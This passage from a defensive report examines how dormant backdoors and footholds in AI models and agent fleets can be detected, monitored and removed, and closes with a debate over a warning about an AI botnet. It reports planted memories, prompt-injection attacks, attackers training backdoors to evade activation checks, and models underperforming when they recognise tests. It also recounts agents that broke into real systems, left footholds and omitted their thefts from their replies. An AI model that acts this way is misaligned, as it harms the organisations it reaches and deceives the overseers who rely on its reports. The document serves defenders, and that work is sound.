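These results are good, but they include only 13 clean models. By the same arithmetic as before, finding no false alarms among 13 models is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 21%. If the measured rates are accurate, a clean scan would also reduce the odds that a model has a backdoor of this kind only by a factor of about eight. That helps a great deal if the model came from a reputable developer, but much less if there was already a strong reason to suspect it.

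The scanner works best on fixed triggers and may miss one that varies or depends on context, such as the combinations of topics used in Back-Reveal. It also depends on the model having memorised its poisoned examples. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried the approach on a backdoor they had trained themselves and found only weak evidence of such memorisation. An organisation that uses a model only through its provider's online service doesn't have the weights, so it would have to rely on the provider to run the scan.

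### Comparing a suspect with a clean model

Haselhorst and colleagues developed a method that does not need memorised examples. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to imitate the suspect model's activations, the numbers its internal units produce as it processes text, on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the public model should learn the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden rule.

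The researchers then give both models a wider set of prompts. For each prompt $x$, they add up the distance between the two models' activations $h$ over all layers $\ell$:

$$
s(x)=\sum_{\ell}\big\lVert h_{\ell}^{\text{imitation}}(x)-h_{\ell}^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big\rVert
$$

A high score means the suspect is doing something with the prompt that the imitation did not learn. Prompts close in meaning to the trigger also tend to score highly, so a defender can get a clue without finding the trigger itself.

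The tests covered eight backdoored models, four of which other researchers had made. In all eight, prompts containing the real trigger scored far above ordinary ones. A defender wouldn't have those prompts, so the more useful test ranks 518 topics, which a language model wrote without being told about any backdoor. For every backdoored model, topics related to its backdoor ranked higher than they would have in a random order. One model misbehaved when users expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Just mentioning the books did not activate the backdoor, yet "harry potter" ranked first among the 518 topics.

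The test was somewhat easier than a real audit because the researchers had asked for a few topics close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would include some. The output is also a ranking for a person to interpret, not a classification of the model as compromised or clean, so it has no false-alarm rate comparable with the scanner's. An auditor who investigated the top 5% of topics would have to read about 26 of them even for a clean model.

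The method is weakest against arbitrary strings such as random passwords, because no ordinary prompt is close to them in meaning, so ordinary prompts give little clue to them. Haselhorst and colleagues tested only models with between 7 and 9 billion parameters and have no evidence on much larger ones.

The researchers also considered an attacker who knows about the method and trains the backdoored model to keep its activations close to those of the clean model. This made the Harry Potter backdoor much less reliable. At the strongest setting of one version, the topic fell from first to 86th place, but the backdoor worked only 13% of the time. They conclude that an attacker cannot hide the signal without sacrificing the behaviour. That may be too optimistic for a fleet, since ten independent attempts at 13% each would have about a 75% chance of succeeding at least once.

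### What autoencoders add

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks a model's activations down into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features correspond to ideas that a person can recognise. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, applied one to the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and those of the original:

$$
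\Delta a=a_{\text{fine-tuned}}-a_{\text{original}}
$$

Features learned from the difference between the two models' activations describe what fine-tuning changed. Kumar's test model had only 360 million parameters and wrote insecure database code when its context gave a particular year, much like the first Sleeper Agents models. In most conditions, the best feature was active only when the trigger was present. A crosscoder, which reads both models' activations together, almost completely failed.

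The best feature was active in a quarter of the triggered cases, but this figure is misleadingly low because the method capped scores at 25%. Kumar counted a feature as active only in the top 5% of the 2,500 test samples, or 125 samples, and 500 samples contained the trigger.

A bigger limitation is that Kumar needed the clean original model and samples labelled as triggered or not, and used those labels to select the best of thousands of features. A defender who had such labels would already know the trigger. The experiment is good evidence that this backdoor left a distinct trace in the activations, but not that someone could find the trace without knowing what to look for.

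A defender who finds and removes only the internal feature that recognises a backdoor's trigger might leave the backdoor working. *LLM Forensics* (2026), a study from the French research institute Inria, examined models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not control the switch. Removing certain other features suppressed it, and activating some of those caused it without the trigger.

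### Microsoft's November 2026 study

The backdoors described so far came from training. In *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft showed that an attacker could also plant one by editing fewer than ten of a model's neurons, the small units in its network. They chose neurons that had almost no effect on the model's ordinary output. The edited model behaved normally until it encountered a trigger, then produced a command chosen in advance. On ordinary test questions and tasks, one edited model performed much like the original.

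The attacker must be able to alter the stored weights, but could be someone inside the company that made the model or a stranger who republishes it. An AI agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.5, discovered the central idea in February 2026. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, reports that Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique.

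Zeng and colleagues then used two newer AI models as auditors to look for the edits in a set of 114 edited copies of three models and 103 unedited public models. Each auditor examined one model at a time, in a fresh session of up to two hours. It could inspect the weights and run the model, but had no clean copy for comparison and no hint about the trigger or the location of the edit.

| Auditor | Models examined | Judged edited | Judged clean | No decision |
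|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 73% | 0% | 27% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 unedited | 1% | 0% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 56% | 41% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 unedited | 2% | 93% | 5% |

Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) calls the threat "detectable by frontier agents". That is true for most of these edited models, and the two auditors, Opus 5.5 and Astra, rarely flagged a clean one. But Opus 5.5 wrongly cleared 47 edited models. On these figures, its verdict of "clean" would cut the odds of an edit by only a little more than half. Astra never cleared any model, but it reached no decision on almost every clean one, so the lack of a decision from Astra would be stronger evidence that a model is clean, cutting the odds of an edit by nearly three-quarters.

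The researchers also built a simpler detector from five measurements of a model's weights, such as whether the weights attached to one neuron are unusually large or small. They fitted it to 151 of the models and tested it on the other 66. It caught 32 of 35 edited models (91.4%) and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones (9.7%). Two of the measurements came from studying how AI models had recognised the edits, and the other three came from knowing how the edits worked. With only the first two, the detector caught the same share of edited models but wrongly flagged 32% of the clean ones. Its low false-alarm rate therefore depends on knowing the attack, and nobody has shown that it would work against a different kind of edit.

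Even a false-alarm rate of 9.7% would be a problem for a public model library. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 1,000 models contained an edit of this kind. In a library of 100,000, the detector would catch about 91 of the 100 edited models and wrongly flag nearly 9,700 clean ones. Fewer than 1% of its alarms would be genuine, so it could at best select models for closer examination.

Comparing a model's weights with the originals is more reliable. Legitimate fine-tuning changes many weights slightly, while these edits change a few weights a lot. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, told readers of Microsoft's research blog that reliable detection requires this comparison and that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe", as Pogorelec reports. The comparison would presumably be less useful against a backdoor introduced by fine-tuning, which also changes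 many weights. It also requires a trustworthy original, and a valid digital signature confirms who signed a model but doesn't establish that the model is safe.

Zeng and colleagues mostly measured whether an edited model would produce the planted command at set points in recorded sessions. They did not let triggered agents run freely, so the study does not establish how often a complete attack would succeed.

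### Catching the start of the behaviour

In 2024, Anthropic tested a simple detector called a linear probe on its sleeper agents. The probe computes a weighted sum of the model's activations and treats a high total as a sign that the model is about to misbehave. The researchers found the weights by comparing the model's activations on pairs of general, contrasting texts that did not contain the trigger.

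The probes worked across several base models, triggers and training methods, and for two kinds of misbehaviour (writing insecure code and insulting the user). Matsuoka gives their reported AUROC as above 99%, which means a probe had more than a 99% chance of scoring a randomly chosen case of misbehaviour higher than a randomly chosen normal one.

A probe with a high AUROC can still raise too many false alarms to be practical. If a fleet handled 10 million tasks a day and the probe wrongly flagged 0.1% of them, it would raise 10,000 false alarms daily. It is also unclear whether the results apply beyond models that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave. Anthropic left open whether probes would catch a model that had become deceptive on its own, and Matsuoka notes that an attacker who knew about a probe could train a backdoor to evade it.

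Before release, a probe has the same weakness as ordinary testing, because it has nothing to detect unless a test happens to contain the trigger. It is more useful on a deployed model, where it can check every request. Unlike methods that scan a stored model, it does not have to identify the trigger or judge the whole model in advance.

| Method | Goal | What the defender needs | Largest model tested |
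|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger reconstruction | Find the trigger | The weights, and poisoned examples that the model has memorised | 14 billion parameters |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning | Find signs of a hidden behaviour and clues to its trigger | The weights, a clean public model and prompts near the trigger | 9 billion |
| Autoencoder on activation differences | Isolate a known backdoor's trace | The weights, the clean original and labelled triggered samples | 360 million |
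| Audit by an AI agent | Find that someone has edited the weights | The weights | 31 billion |
| Linear probe | Catch the start of the behaviour | Access to activations while the model runs | Not comparable |

### Instructions added after the test

These methods all examine the model, but many footholds are outside it. An agent could pass every test and later save a false memory from a document, without any change to its weights. Scans of skills have a similar weakness, because the external pages a skill relies on can change after the skill is approved.

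A developer can instead test the whole agent, with the memory, tools and permissions it will have in use. Matsuoka recommends varying the dates, languages and tool descriptions, using conversations of several turns, and placing fake secrets where a compromised agent might steal them. The tests should also cover restarts, summaries of old memories, restored backups and contact with other agents, since a planted instruction can survive or return through any of these.

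This is a better test, but its result is out of date as soon as the agent saves something new. Agents that start identical also accumulate different memories, so a result for one may not apply to another. And a planted memory can be as hard to activate by chance as a backdoor in the model's weights, since false memories in the sleeper memory experiments rarely affected requests on unrelated subjects.

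### Models that suspect a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises the test. Kaur notes that models can deliberately underperform on evaluations they detect. A model that suspects it is being tested is not necessarily hiding anything. But if a model misbehaved only when it believed a situation was real, the $q$ used earlier would be close to zero in every test it recognised.

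Kaur argues that a model able to recognise tests would also undermine the statistics, because the formula for a clean result treats each test as a separate piece of evidence. If the model followed a single policy of behaving well whenever it recognised a test, it would in effect make one choice and repeat it, so 10,000 clean results could provide little more evidence than one.

Examining activations may help because it does not depend on the model revealing the behaviour in its output. One of the models that Haselhorst and colleagues examined had been trained to answer multiple-choice questions badly unless it received a password. Even without the password, its activations on multiple-choice questions differed sharply from those on other prompts. To see this difference, a defender would only have to think of including some multiple-choice questions among the test prompts.

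## Can monitoring find a foothold in a running fleet?

Once a fleet is in use, anyone who can reach an agent's memory, skills or credentials can plant a foothold that earlier tests could not have caught. Defenders can monitor for it without reproducing the trigger that would activate it. A foothold must get onto the system and stay there, and either step can leave evidence even if the foothold never acts.

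### What a waiting foothold exposes

| Sign | Record that would show it | What counts as normal |
|---|---|---|
| The act of placing it | Logs of memory writes, installations, changed settings and new accounts | Each change follows from a user's request or an approved update |
| The changed state it leaves | A comparison of current files, skills and settings with a saved copy | The two match, or someone can explain each difference |
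| Check-ins with its operator | Network logs kept outside the agent | Agents contact only the services that their work requires |
| Unused access that should not exist | A list of accounts, keys and permissions, with the date of last use | Each has an owner, a purpose and an expiry date |

Few footholds show all four signs. For example, a false memory does not contact anyone. A stolen password changes nothing on the system, so only the theft or a later login can reveal it. A model that already had a backdoor when the company downloaded it will match the saved copy exactly, so comparing the two will not reveal the backdoor.

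A defender who wasn't recording when a foothold was placed has missed the act, but can still look for the changed state, which persists. CISA's *Joint Guidance Identifying and Mitigating LOTL* (2024), written with other agencies, covers intruders who "live off the land" by using tools already on the system, as Volt Typhoon does. It notes that regular inventories can catch what event logs missed, either because the logs recorded the wrong events or because the intruder acted before anyone improved them. For a foothold that may have been waiting for months, the changed state is probably the most dependable of the four signs.

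Check-ins are harder to catch afterwards, because network traffic leaves no trace unless a sensor records it. CISA suggests looking for connections made directly to a numerical internet address, without the usual domain name lookup. The sensor's location also matters. Matsuoka describes ShadowLeak, a 2025 demonstration in which an email with hidden instructions got ChatGPT's research agent to send out data from the user's inbox. The request came from the provider's servers, so the user's browser and the employer's security software might have recorded nothing. A company whose agents run on someone else's servers therefore needs the provider's logs as well as its own.

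CISA notes that the accounts automated tools use often have privileges they don't need and no second login step. It recommends defining when each tool runs, which machines it connects and which accounts it can affect, so that anything else stands out. This works well for a backup program that runs at midnight, but AI agents are less regular. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that the same prompt can lead to different actions at different times. A baseline for agents will probably work better if it covers what stays the same throughout a job, such as the agent's credentials and the systems it may reach, and leaves out the exact order of its actions.

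### Knowing what should be there

Defenders need a list of authorized accounts to spot an unauthorized one. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends giving each agent its own cryptographic identity, keeping a registry of these identities and regularly comparing the registry with the agents that are running. It says any agent or key missing from the registry should be denied access. It also recommends a second registry for outside components, and a list of approved tools and versions.

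An unregistered account is strong evidence because it has few innocent explanations, and staff can often find out whether it is legitimate by asking whoever might have created it. A daily comparison with the registry might have caught the administrator account that OpenAI's agents created in June 2026 well before an outage led staff to it. Where agents create sub-agents, the set of running agents changes constantly, so the comparison has to be automatic and the registry should show which agent created which.

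Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a study led by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy on detecting offensive AI agents, would extend this idea beyond a single organisation. They propose that agents present identifiers whenever they deal with operators of critical infrastructure. This would give the operators records of agent activity, which they now almost entirely lack. An identifier shows which agent is acting, but not whether that agent's memory contains a planted instruction. Identifiers would help most in tracing an agent after a compromise is discovered, and in making agents without identifiers conspicuous.

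The next step is to check whether any registered part has changed. Matsuoka recommends recording a digital fingerprint or signed version of the whole deployed system, including the model and its add-ons, the prompt templates, the harness, the skills, the tool descriptions and an approved copy of the memory. Staff should then treat any change as a new release that needs its own security review. The Australian Signals Directorate also wants agents to prove that they are running the expected, unmodified code.

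A comparison can reveal a foothold only if the saved copy predates it. If staff record their baseline six months after an intruder arrived, the baseline will include the foothold, which will then look normal. Fingerprints are also of little use for checking memory, which legitimately changes every day.

For memory, a record of who wrote each entry is more useful. Matsuoka proposes that the system store each entry's origin, author, owner and trust level, along with what it was derived from. In the earlier example of an email that falsely claims a user wants invoices forwarded, this record would show that the "preference" came from an outside email. Staff could then search for all stored instructions that came from outside, and would have far less to read than the whole store. Because agents save reworded copies of what they retrieve, staff could also use the record to trace an original entry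 to its copies.

The harness should create these records, since a model that has accepted a false claim may record it as the user's own. Matsuoka suggests letting entries with low trust expire. That would remove some planted instructions that nobody had found, but presumably some useful memories as well.

### Logs that agents cannot change

An intruder who controls an agent can use the agent's own permissions to remove the evidence. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent that installs security patches. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch to every device and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both because its permissions allow it. The Directorate's guidance recommends that agents have no write access to logs and that any request to delete logs require a person's approval before it is carried out.

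CISA recommends sending logs to a separate central store where nobody can alter existing entries. This also lets organisations keep logs longer, since routers and similar devices have little storage and soon overwrite their own. Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days, which may be far too soon for a dormant foothold.

Matsuoka says the logs should contain the model versions, prompts, tool descriptions, the agent's proposed actions, whether the tool broker allowed them, network destinations and results. Staff have to record these at the time, because running the same prompt again may not reproduce the same action. Such records can support a very detailed reconstruction. After the July 2026 break-in, Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the intruding agents.

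Agents' logs are also harder to read than those of ordinary software. The Australian Signals Directorate describes them as very large, repetitive and loosely structured, and warns that tools may act outside the part of the system the operator monitors. It recommends several independent monitoring systems that check agents' own reports against the system logs. A mismatch alone deserves attention, because the SilentCall agents in the laboratory left their thefts out of their replies.

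Logging can also fail without anyone noticing. A software update or a changed setting may stop events from reaching the central store, so CISA advises checking regularly that they still arrive and set off alerts.

### Searching without an alert

In threat hunting, staff look for an intruder even though no alarm has gone off. CISA's guide says this is necessary because defenders rarely detect the agency's red teams, which attack organisations with their permission to test their defences and often use only the tools already on the network. Many of the organisations had no baseline to compare against, or had more alerts than anyone could work through. NSA's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), issued with agencies from several other countries, strongly urges network defenders to hunt for malicious activity.

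A hunt usually begins with a guess about what an intruder might have left. If staff suspected that someone had planted a standing instruction through a shared skill, they would search every agent's start-up instructions for text that isn't in the approved copy, find out when it appeared, and check what else changed on those agents around that time. CISA advises recording which systems the team has searched and which questions remain open. In a fleet, the record should also include the date of each search, because a clean agent can pick up the instruction again from one that nobody has searched yet.

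Anthropic's July 2026 review of its own cyber tests was a hunt of this kind, since no alarm had prompted it. According to Matsuoka, the company found six test runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500, in which its models had reached real organisations' systems. Two of the organisations that Anthropic contacted had not detected the activity. Anthropic was looking for past intrusions, not dormant footholds, but the review shows that searching stored records can find what the victims' own monitoring missed.

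Defenders can also set up honeypots, which are decoy systems with no real use, so anyone who interacts with one is suspect. Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend honeypots designed to attract AI agents, partly to learn how such agents behave, since knowledge of their characteristic signs is "almost entirely lacking". A honeypot cannot reveal a foothold that does nothing, but it might reveal one that spreads, such as the text that AgentWorm's carriers kept sending to other agents. For example, a request to edit a decoy agent's start-up instructions would be suspicious because the decoy has no job, so nobody has a good reason to send it one.

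Mittelsteadt and colleagues also cite modelling in which modest improvements in detection sharply reduce an attacker's chance of success, because an attacker who has to keep trying can be caught at each attempt. This argument is weaker for footholds that make no attempts while dormant. Their risk of discovery depends mostly on how often and how well someone looks for them.

### One find among a thousand

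A large number of footholds can make discovery much more likely, even if each is well hidden. Suppose an intruder has $N=1{,}000$ footholds and defenders have a chance of $q=0.1\%$ of finding any particular one in a month. If the discoveries are independent, the chance that defenders find at least one in a month is

$$
1-(1-q)^N=1-0.999^{1000}\approx 63\%
$$

These numbers are only illustrative, and the assumption of independence matters more than either of them. If the footholds are identical and defenders check all of them in the same way, a check that misses one copy will miss the others too. Suppose the 1,000 copies are spread evenly over several organisations, each of which uses a single method that finds either all of its copies or none:

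| How defenders check the 1,000 copies | Chance of at least one find in a month |
|---|---|
| Independently, copy by copy | 63% |
| 100 organisations, each with its own method | 9.5% |
| 10 organisations, each with its own method | 1.0% |
| The same method everywhere | 0.1% |

Every row has the same average of one copy found a month. But in the last row, all 1,000 copies are found together, about once every 83 years. A fleet whose operator runs one scanner on every agent is close to the last row. Varying the checks, or having a different team repeat them by other means, moves the fleet up the table.

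Finding the first foothold is also much more valuable when the footholds are identical. Botnets and worms tend to do the same thing on every machine, so a single shared signature (a feature defenders can use to recognise an attack) may be enough to stop them all, as Mittelsteadt and colleagues point out. Reused code revealed the connections between Stuxnet, Duqu and Flame, three malware campaigns that had looked separate.

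If discoveries are independent and no information is shared, each foothold has a 98.8% chance of going undetected for a year. If the first discovery exposed all the others at once, that chance would fall to $0.999^{12000}$, or about six in a million.

Real cases lie between these extremes, because whoever finds the foothold has to recognise it and warn others, who then have to act. If only one discovery in ten led to a useful warning, the chance of such a warning within a year would still be about 70%. But the foothold could remain after the warning, as Conficker did on many machines.

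An attacker can divide an operation among several models and platforms so that no single provider has enough information to recognise it. To spread warnings faster, Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose a common format for security alerts about agents and an exchange where AI companies, cloud providers and others would pool what they see.

Footholds may also become less alike. Mittelsteadt and colleagues mention PROMPTFLUX, malware documented by Google in 2025 that uses a language model to rewrite its code every hour. A signature taken from one copy might not match the next. Comparison with a known-good copy avoids this problem because it flags any unexplained change. Investigators may also be able to trace one foothold to others with different code if they arrived through the same skill or use the same stolen key.

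### What false alarms cost

False alarms can swamp the genuine ones in a running fleet, as they can in a scan of a model library. Matsuoka reports the results of a detector for prompts that copy themselves from one email assistant to another. In its authors' tests, it caught every attack and wrongly flagged 1.5% of normal cases. Suppose a detector for skills were equally accurate, and someone ran it on the 98,380 skills that Liu and colleagues collected, treating the 157 that they confirmed as the only malicious ones. The share of alarms that were genuine would be

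$$
\frac{157}{157+0.015\times 98{,}223}\approx 9.6\%
$$

The detector would catch all 157 malicious skills and flag about 1,470 harmless ones. At half an hour per alarm, one person would need about 20 weeks to review them all. A company's own fleet may contain no malicious skills, in which case every alarm would be false.

A second check helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it also caught every malicious skill and independently flagged 1.5% of the harmless ones by mistake, only about 22 false alarms would remain, and 88% of the alarms would be genuine. Two scanners that both read the skill's text would probably fall short of this result, since both might flag the same legitimate backup tool. Combining a text scan with a record of who installed the skill and why should come closer. CISA similarly says that intruders who use ordinary tools rarely leave one clear sign in their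 traffic, so defenders have to combine several weak ones.

CISA's red teams found that scanners and routine maintenance often perform privileged actions that look suspicious and overwhelm analysts with log entries. Fleets of agents with administrative permissions will presumably add to the volume. One remedy is to choose a small set of administrative tools, log their use in detail, and block all others or trigger an alert when they are used. Mittelsteadt and colleagues also recommend using AI to sort and interpret alerts. That may be the only way to keep up, but the sorting system will read text that an intruder may have written. It would be safer if the system could not delete evidence or close serious alerts by itself.

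Matsuoka asks detector developers to publish false-alarm rates for realistic conditions, the delay before an alarm, and exactly what the detector recognises.

### Whether to watch or contain first

Published advice differs on what defenders should do after finding a foothold. *NSA, others guide to counter China's state-sponsored actors* reports that the agencies behind NSA's 2025 advisory recommend learning the full extent of an intruder's access before making any visible response. An intruder who notices the response can fall back on a foothold that the defenders have not found. For a fleet of agents, Matsuoka recommends containment first, with staff revoking the agents' credentials, blocking outgoing traffic, stopping agents from forwarding messages or synchronising with one another, making shared storage read-only and isolating the affected machines.

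The advice differs because the agencies were writing about spies, who can be watched for another week with little loss, while Matsuoka has in mind a rule that could delete a company's data at any moment. The right choice depends on what the agents carrying the foothold are authorized to do. If they can destroy something irreplaceable, containing them first seems better, even if it warns the intruder. In either case, staff can do work that the intruder is unlikely to notice, such as copying the logs, making a protected backup and comparing stored files on a separate machine.

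### What has to be rebuilt

Deleting the trigger or replacing the model does not remove a planted memory or skill. An agent that cannot carry out the harmful action may still spread the planted rule.

A clean-up may have to cover many places, as the package worm Mini Shai-Hulud showed in May 2026. According to Matsuoka, it compromised about 323 packages. It left start-up hooks in coding agents' settings and a task that ran whenever someone opened the project in a code editor. It also searched the computer for other projects to copy both into. A developer who removed the package and cleaned one project could have been infected again by opening another.

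After containment, Matsuoka's recovery plan goes roughly in this order:

1. Preserve the outside logs, and record fingerprints of the model, its add-ons, the memory, the document stores, the skills, the start-up instructions and all other settings.
2. Compare each of these with a known-good copy, since a comparison of the model alone can miss the likeliest hiding places.
3. Rebuild each store from a protected source. Staff should reinstall skills from a fixed list of versions, check start-up hooks and editor tasks one by one, and reconstruct memory from entries whose origin they know.
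4. Replace the credentials, and check that the tool broker still has the right rules.
5. Return network and messaging access gradually, after tests with harmless decoys.

Restoring the whole memory database from a backup would be quicker than rebuilding it, but the backup has to be from before the foothold arrived, and staff usually have to find that date in the logs. If no backup is old enough, they have to rebuild the database from the original sources. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends keeping earlier versions of agents so that operators can return to one that behaved well, but this does not by itself undo what the agent has since saved to memory.

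Matsuoka mentions that targeted latent adversarial training, a type of further training, removed backdoors in the weights more effectively in the models tested, even though the trainers did not know the trigger. It may be useful when no clean copy exists, but it does not show that the backdoor is gone.

Staff also have to close the way in, which OpenAI's first rebuild of its server in July 2026 did not fully do.

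### Confirming that nothing returns

Backups, shared stores and other agents can all bring a planted instruction back into a rebuilt agent, so Matsuoka would block synchronisation until staff have dealt with every source. If they then reconnect the sources one at a time and compare the agent with its new fingerprint after each, an unexplained change points to the source that caused it.

An exact search for the old text would miss reworded copies, so staff should also look for entries with the same meaning and any entry whose recorded origin leads back to the removed one. They should repeat the comparison after a restart and after the agent summarises its memories, because either can bring stored text back into use.

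A month without suspicious activity is good evidence against a source of compromise that was active during that month, such as another agent that sends messages every day, but it is no evidence about a backup that nobody has restored. Staff therefore have to restore old backups on an isolated machine and inspect them before anyone needs them in an emergency.

An agent's own behaviour is weak evidence that it is clean. Matsuoka distinguishes four possible test results: the agent recognised the attack, the agent refused it, the outside broker blocked the action, or the system recovered without loss. Only the last two remain reliable if the model or its memory is still compromised. A rebuilt agent that refuses a test instruction may be clean, or the test may have lacked the right trigger.

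## Is dormancy a distinct threat or a stage of familiar ones?

Much of the work of cleaning up a compromised fleet, such as replacing credentials and rebuilding software from trusted sources, is the same as after any serious break-in. Dormant capabilities therefore may not need their own threat model, which is a description of who might attack a system, how they might do it and what defenders can safely assume. A separate threat model is worth having only if it changes what defenders do.

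### The case for separate treatment

One reason to treat dormancy as a distinct threat is that an agent with a dormant capability behaves normally in every test that lacks the trigger, so passing those tests is weak evidence of what it will do later. A sceptic can answer that this is true of any rare fault. For example, a program that crashes only on 29 February passes every test run on another date. Defenders can also look beyond test results. Andres Freund found the XZ Utils backdoor after noticing slow logins, and comparing an agent with a saved copy can expose a planted start-up instruction that has never taken effect.

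But an attacker can choose a trigger that testers will almost certainly miss, whereas accidental faults aren't designed to evade tests. The argument from testing therefore holds up well for model weights, where defenders have no readable rule to look for. It is weaker for memory, skills and accounts, which people can inspect directly.

Different people can place a foothold and trigger it, which is another argument for treating dormancy as a distinct threat, but criminals have worked this way for years. Conficker's creators reportedly leased their botnet to spammers, and groups that specialise in breaking in pass their victims on to extortionists. Agents make it easier for an innocent person to trigger the harm. In the Back-Reveal experiments, the user's own question set off the theft. An administrator who relaxed a restriction could activate the task that AgentWorm had planted. But a logic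 bomb that waits for a date doesn't need a guilty person to trigger it either. The separation between placing and triggering matters most to investigators trying to work out who was responsible.

Many systems can also fail at once without any dormant capability. In 2024 a faulty update from a cyber security firm grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, banks and government offices (Ortutay, 2026, *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*). These organisations were all affected because they depended on the same supplier, not because anyone had planted anything.

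What waiting adds is reach, because a foothold that does nothing can spread further before anyone notices it. A simple model shows by how much. Suppose a bad skill gains $r$ installations a day, and each installed copy has a small chance $\lambda$ per day of leading someone to discover it, independently of the others. After $t$ days there are $rt$ copies, and the chance that nobody has found one is about $e^{-\lambda r t^2/2}$. Setting this to one half gives the typical number of copies in place at the first discovery:

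$$
N=\sqrt{\frac{2r\ln 2}{\lambda}}
$$

With 100 installations a day and a 1% daily chance of discovery per copy, $N$ is about 118. If dormancy cuts that chance to 0.01%, $N$ rises to about 1,180. Making each copy a hundred times less likely to be discovered makes the eventual failure only ten times larger, because every new copy adds another chance of discovery. These figures are illustrative, but they suggest that dormancy worsens a shared weakness without being its main cause.

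The last argument is that stopping the trigger leaves the foothold in place. Incident responders already know this. When FireEye helped to shut down copies of the SolarWinds backdoor, it warned that the intruders might have installed other backdoors. The hiding places in AI agents are less familiar, however. A team that routinely reinstalls software and changes passwords could still reload a memory that the intruders planted. Responders therefore need to check more places, but they don't obviously need a new theory of the threat.

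### The case against

MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used public catalogue of intruders' methods, already has a category for persistence. It covers the ways an intruder keeps access through restarts, changed passwords and other interruptions, for example by creating an account or making code run whenever a certain event occurs. *Mycelium Framework* (Morag, 2026) likewise describes persistence as a normal stage of a botnet, after the break-in and before the operator starts to make money from the botnet.

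For host software and credentials, this objection is largely right. But a persistent capability isn't necessarily dormant. The start-up hooks that Mini Shai-Hulud left in coding agents persisted but ran at every start. Dormancy matters most when an evaluator has to decide how far to trust a clean test result, and a category in a catalogue doesn't help with that decision.

A second objection is that the same limits on authority work with or without dormancy. A tool broker that blocks the deletion of backups will block it whether the instruction arrived a year ago or a second ago. Sophos' *When AI doesn't know the target is real* bases its case for containment on incidents in which nobody had planted anything. It notes that authorising a model to attack one target does not confine the model to that target, and advises operators to assume that an agent can reach the whole internet until their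 containment is shown to prevent it.

Dormancy complicates this advice when an administrator considers lifting a restriction, because months of good behaviour under the restriction are poor evidence of what the agent would do without it.

The agent intrusions of 2026 weaken the case for a separate threat model, because they did not depend on a planted trigger and searching for secret trigger phrases would not have prevented them. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to pass a test. Anthropic's models reached real systems after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The computer scientist Vishal Misra told Ortutay that AI agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" and that sandbox security was extremely lax.

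However, OpenAI's agents did leave footholds behind, and agents in a later test used some of the stolen key material. The incidents are therefore stronger evidence against a threat model based on triggers than against one based on footholds.

There is also no documented case in which someone planted a dormant instruction across a fleet of agents and later used it to cause serious damage. Security teams have limited time and already face thieves who act within seconds. Defenders of the separate model can correctly reply that an unused foothold has no victims to report it, but there would also be no reports if the threat did not exist. Volt Typhoon is better support because it shows that some intruders keep access for years. It is unclear whether such a group would choose to keep that access in AI agents, when stolen passwords have worked so well.

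### Amodei's warning about a persistent botnet

The danger of very large-scale footholds became a subject of public argument in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The essay calls for AI companies to improve their models more slowly, and gives the break-in at Hugging Face as one of two main reasons. Amodei argued that an equally misaligned (inclined to pursue aims its developers did not intend) but more capable swarm of agents could have caused catastrophic damage.

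Amodei worried that a swarm of this kind, if it were more capable and badly aligned, might be able within 6 to 12 months to take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet". He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. Some reports shortened this to a prediction that AI would take over the internet, but he was describing what such a swarm could do.

The warning is only partly about dormancy. A persistent botnet is a large collection of lasting footholds, but a swarm could use them immediately, as OpenAI's agents did with most of theirs.

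Within days, several security specialists rejected the idea that AI agents could take over the internet. In *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026), Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify said that taking over the entire internet would be nearly impossible and very expensive because it consists of many separate networks running different technologies. She thought it more useful to ask what "take over" would mean in practice. Greg Notch of the security company Expel called the idea of a malicious swarm "far-fetched" and objected that such scenarios skip the steps between concept and reality. Sabin also noted that OpenAI's agents had gone astray in a hacking test with their safety classifiers turned off.

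Others thought that a swarm could do great harm without controlling everything. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel said that agents would only have to compromise a few widely used software providers to have a global effect. Jack Nelson of Ivanti, which sells device-management software, said that thousands of agents making "good enough" decisions at machine speed could cause meaningful disruption.

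Both sides can be right because they are discussing different outcomes. The internet's diversity is a strong reason to doubt that every network could be taken over, but it offers much less protection against an attack on a shared supplier, as the SolarWinds case showed. Madduluri's reply therefore supports the concern about damage but doesn't justify the phrase "the entire internet".

Nobody had publicly reported a takeover of this kind by early December 2026, but the period Amodei named doesn't begin until March 2027, so that is not yet evidence against him. In November he published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes laws on risk assessment, auditing, embedded outside evaluators and the pace of development. Anthropic had meanwhile tried to answer another criticism, about who would pay for the computing.

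### Would an AI botnet cost too much to run?

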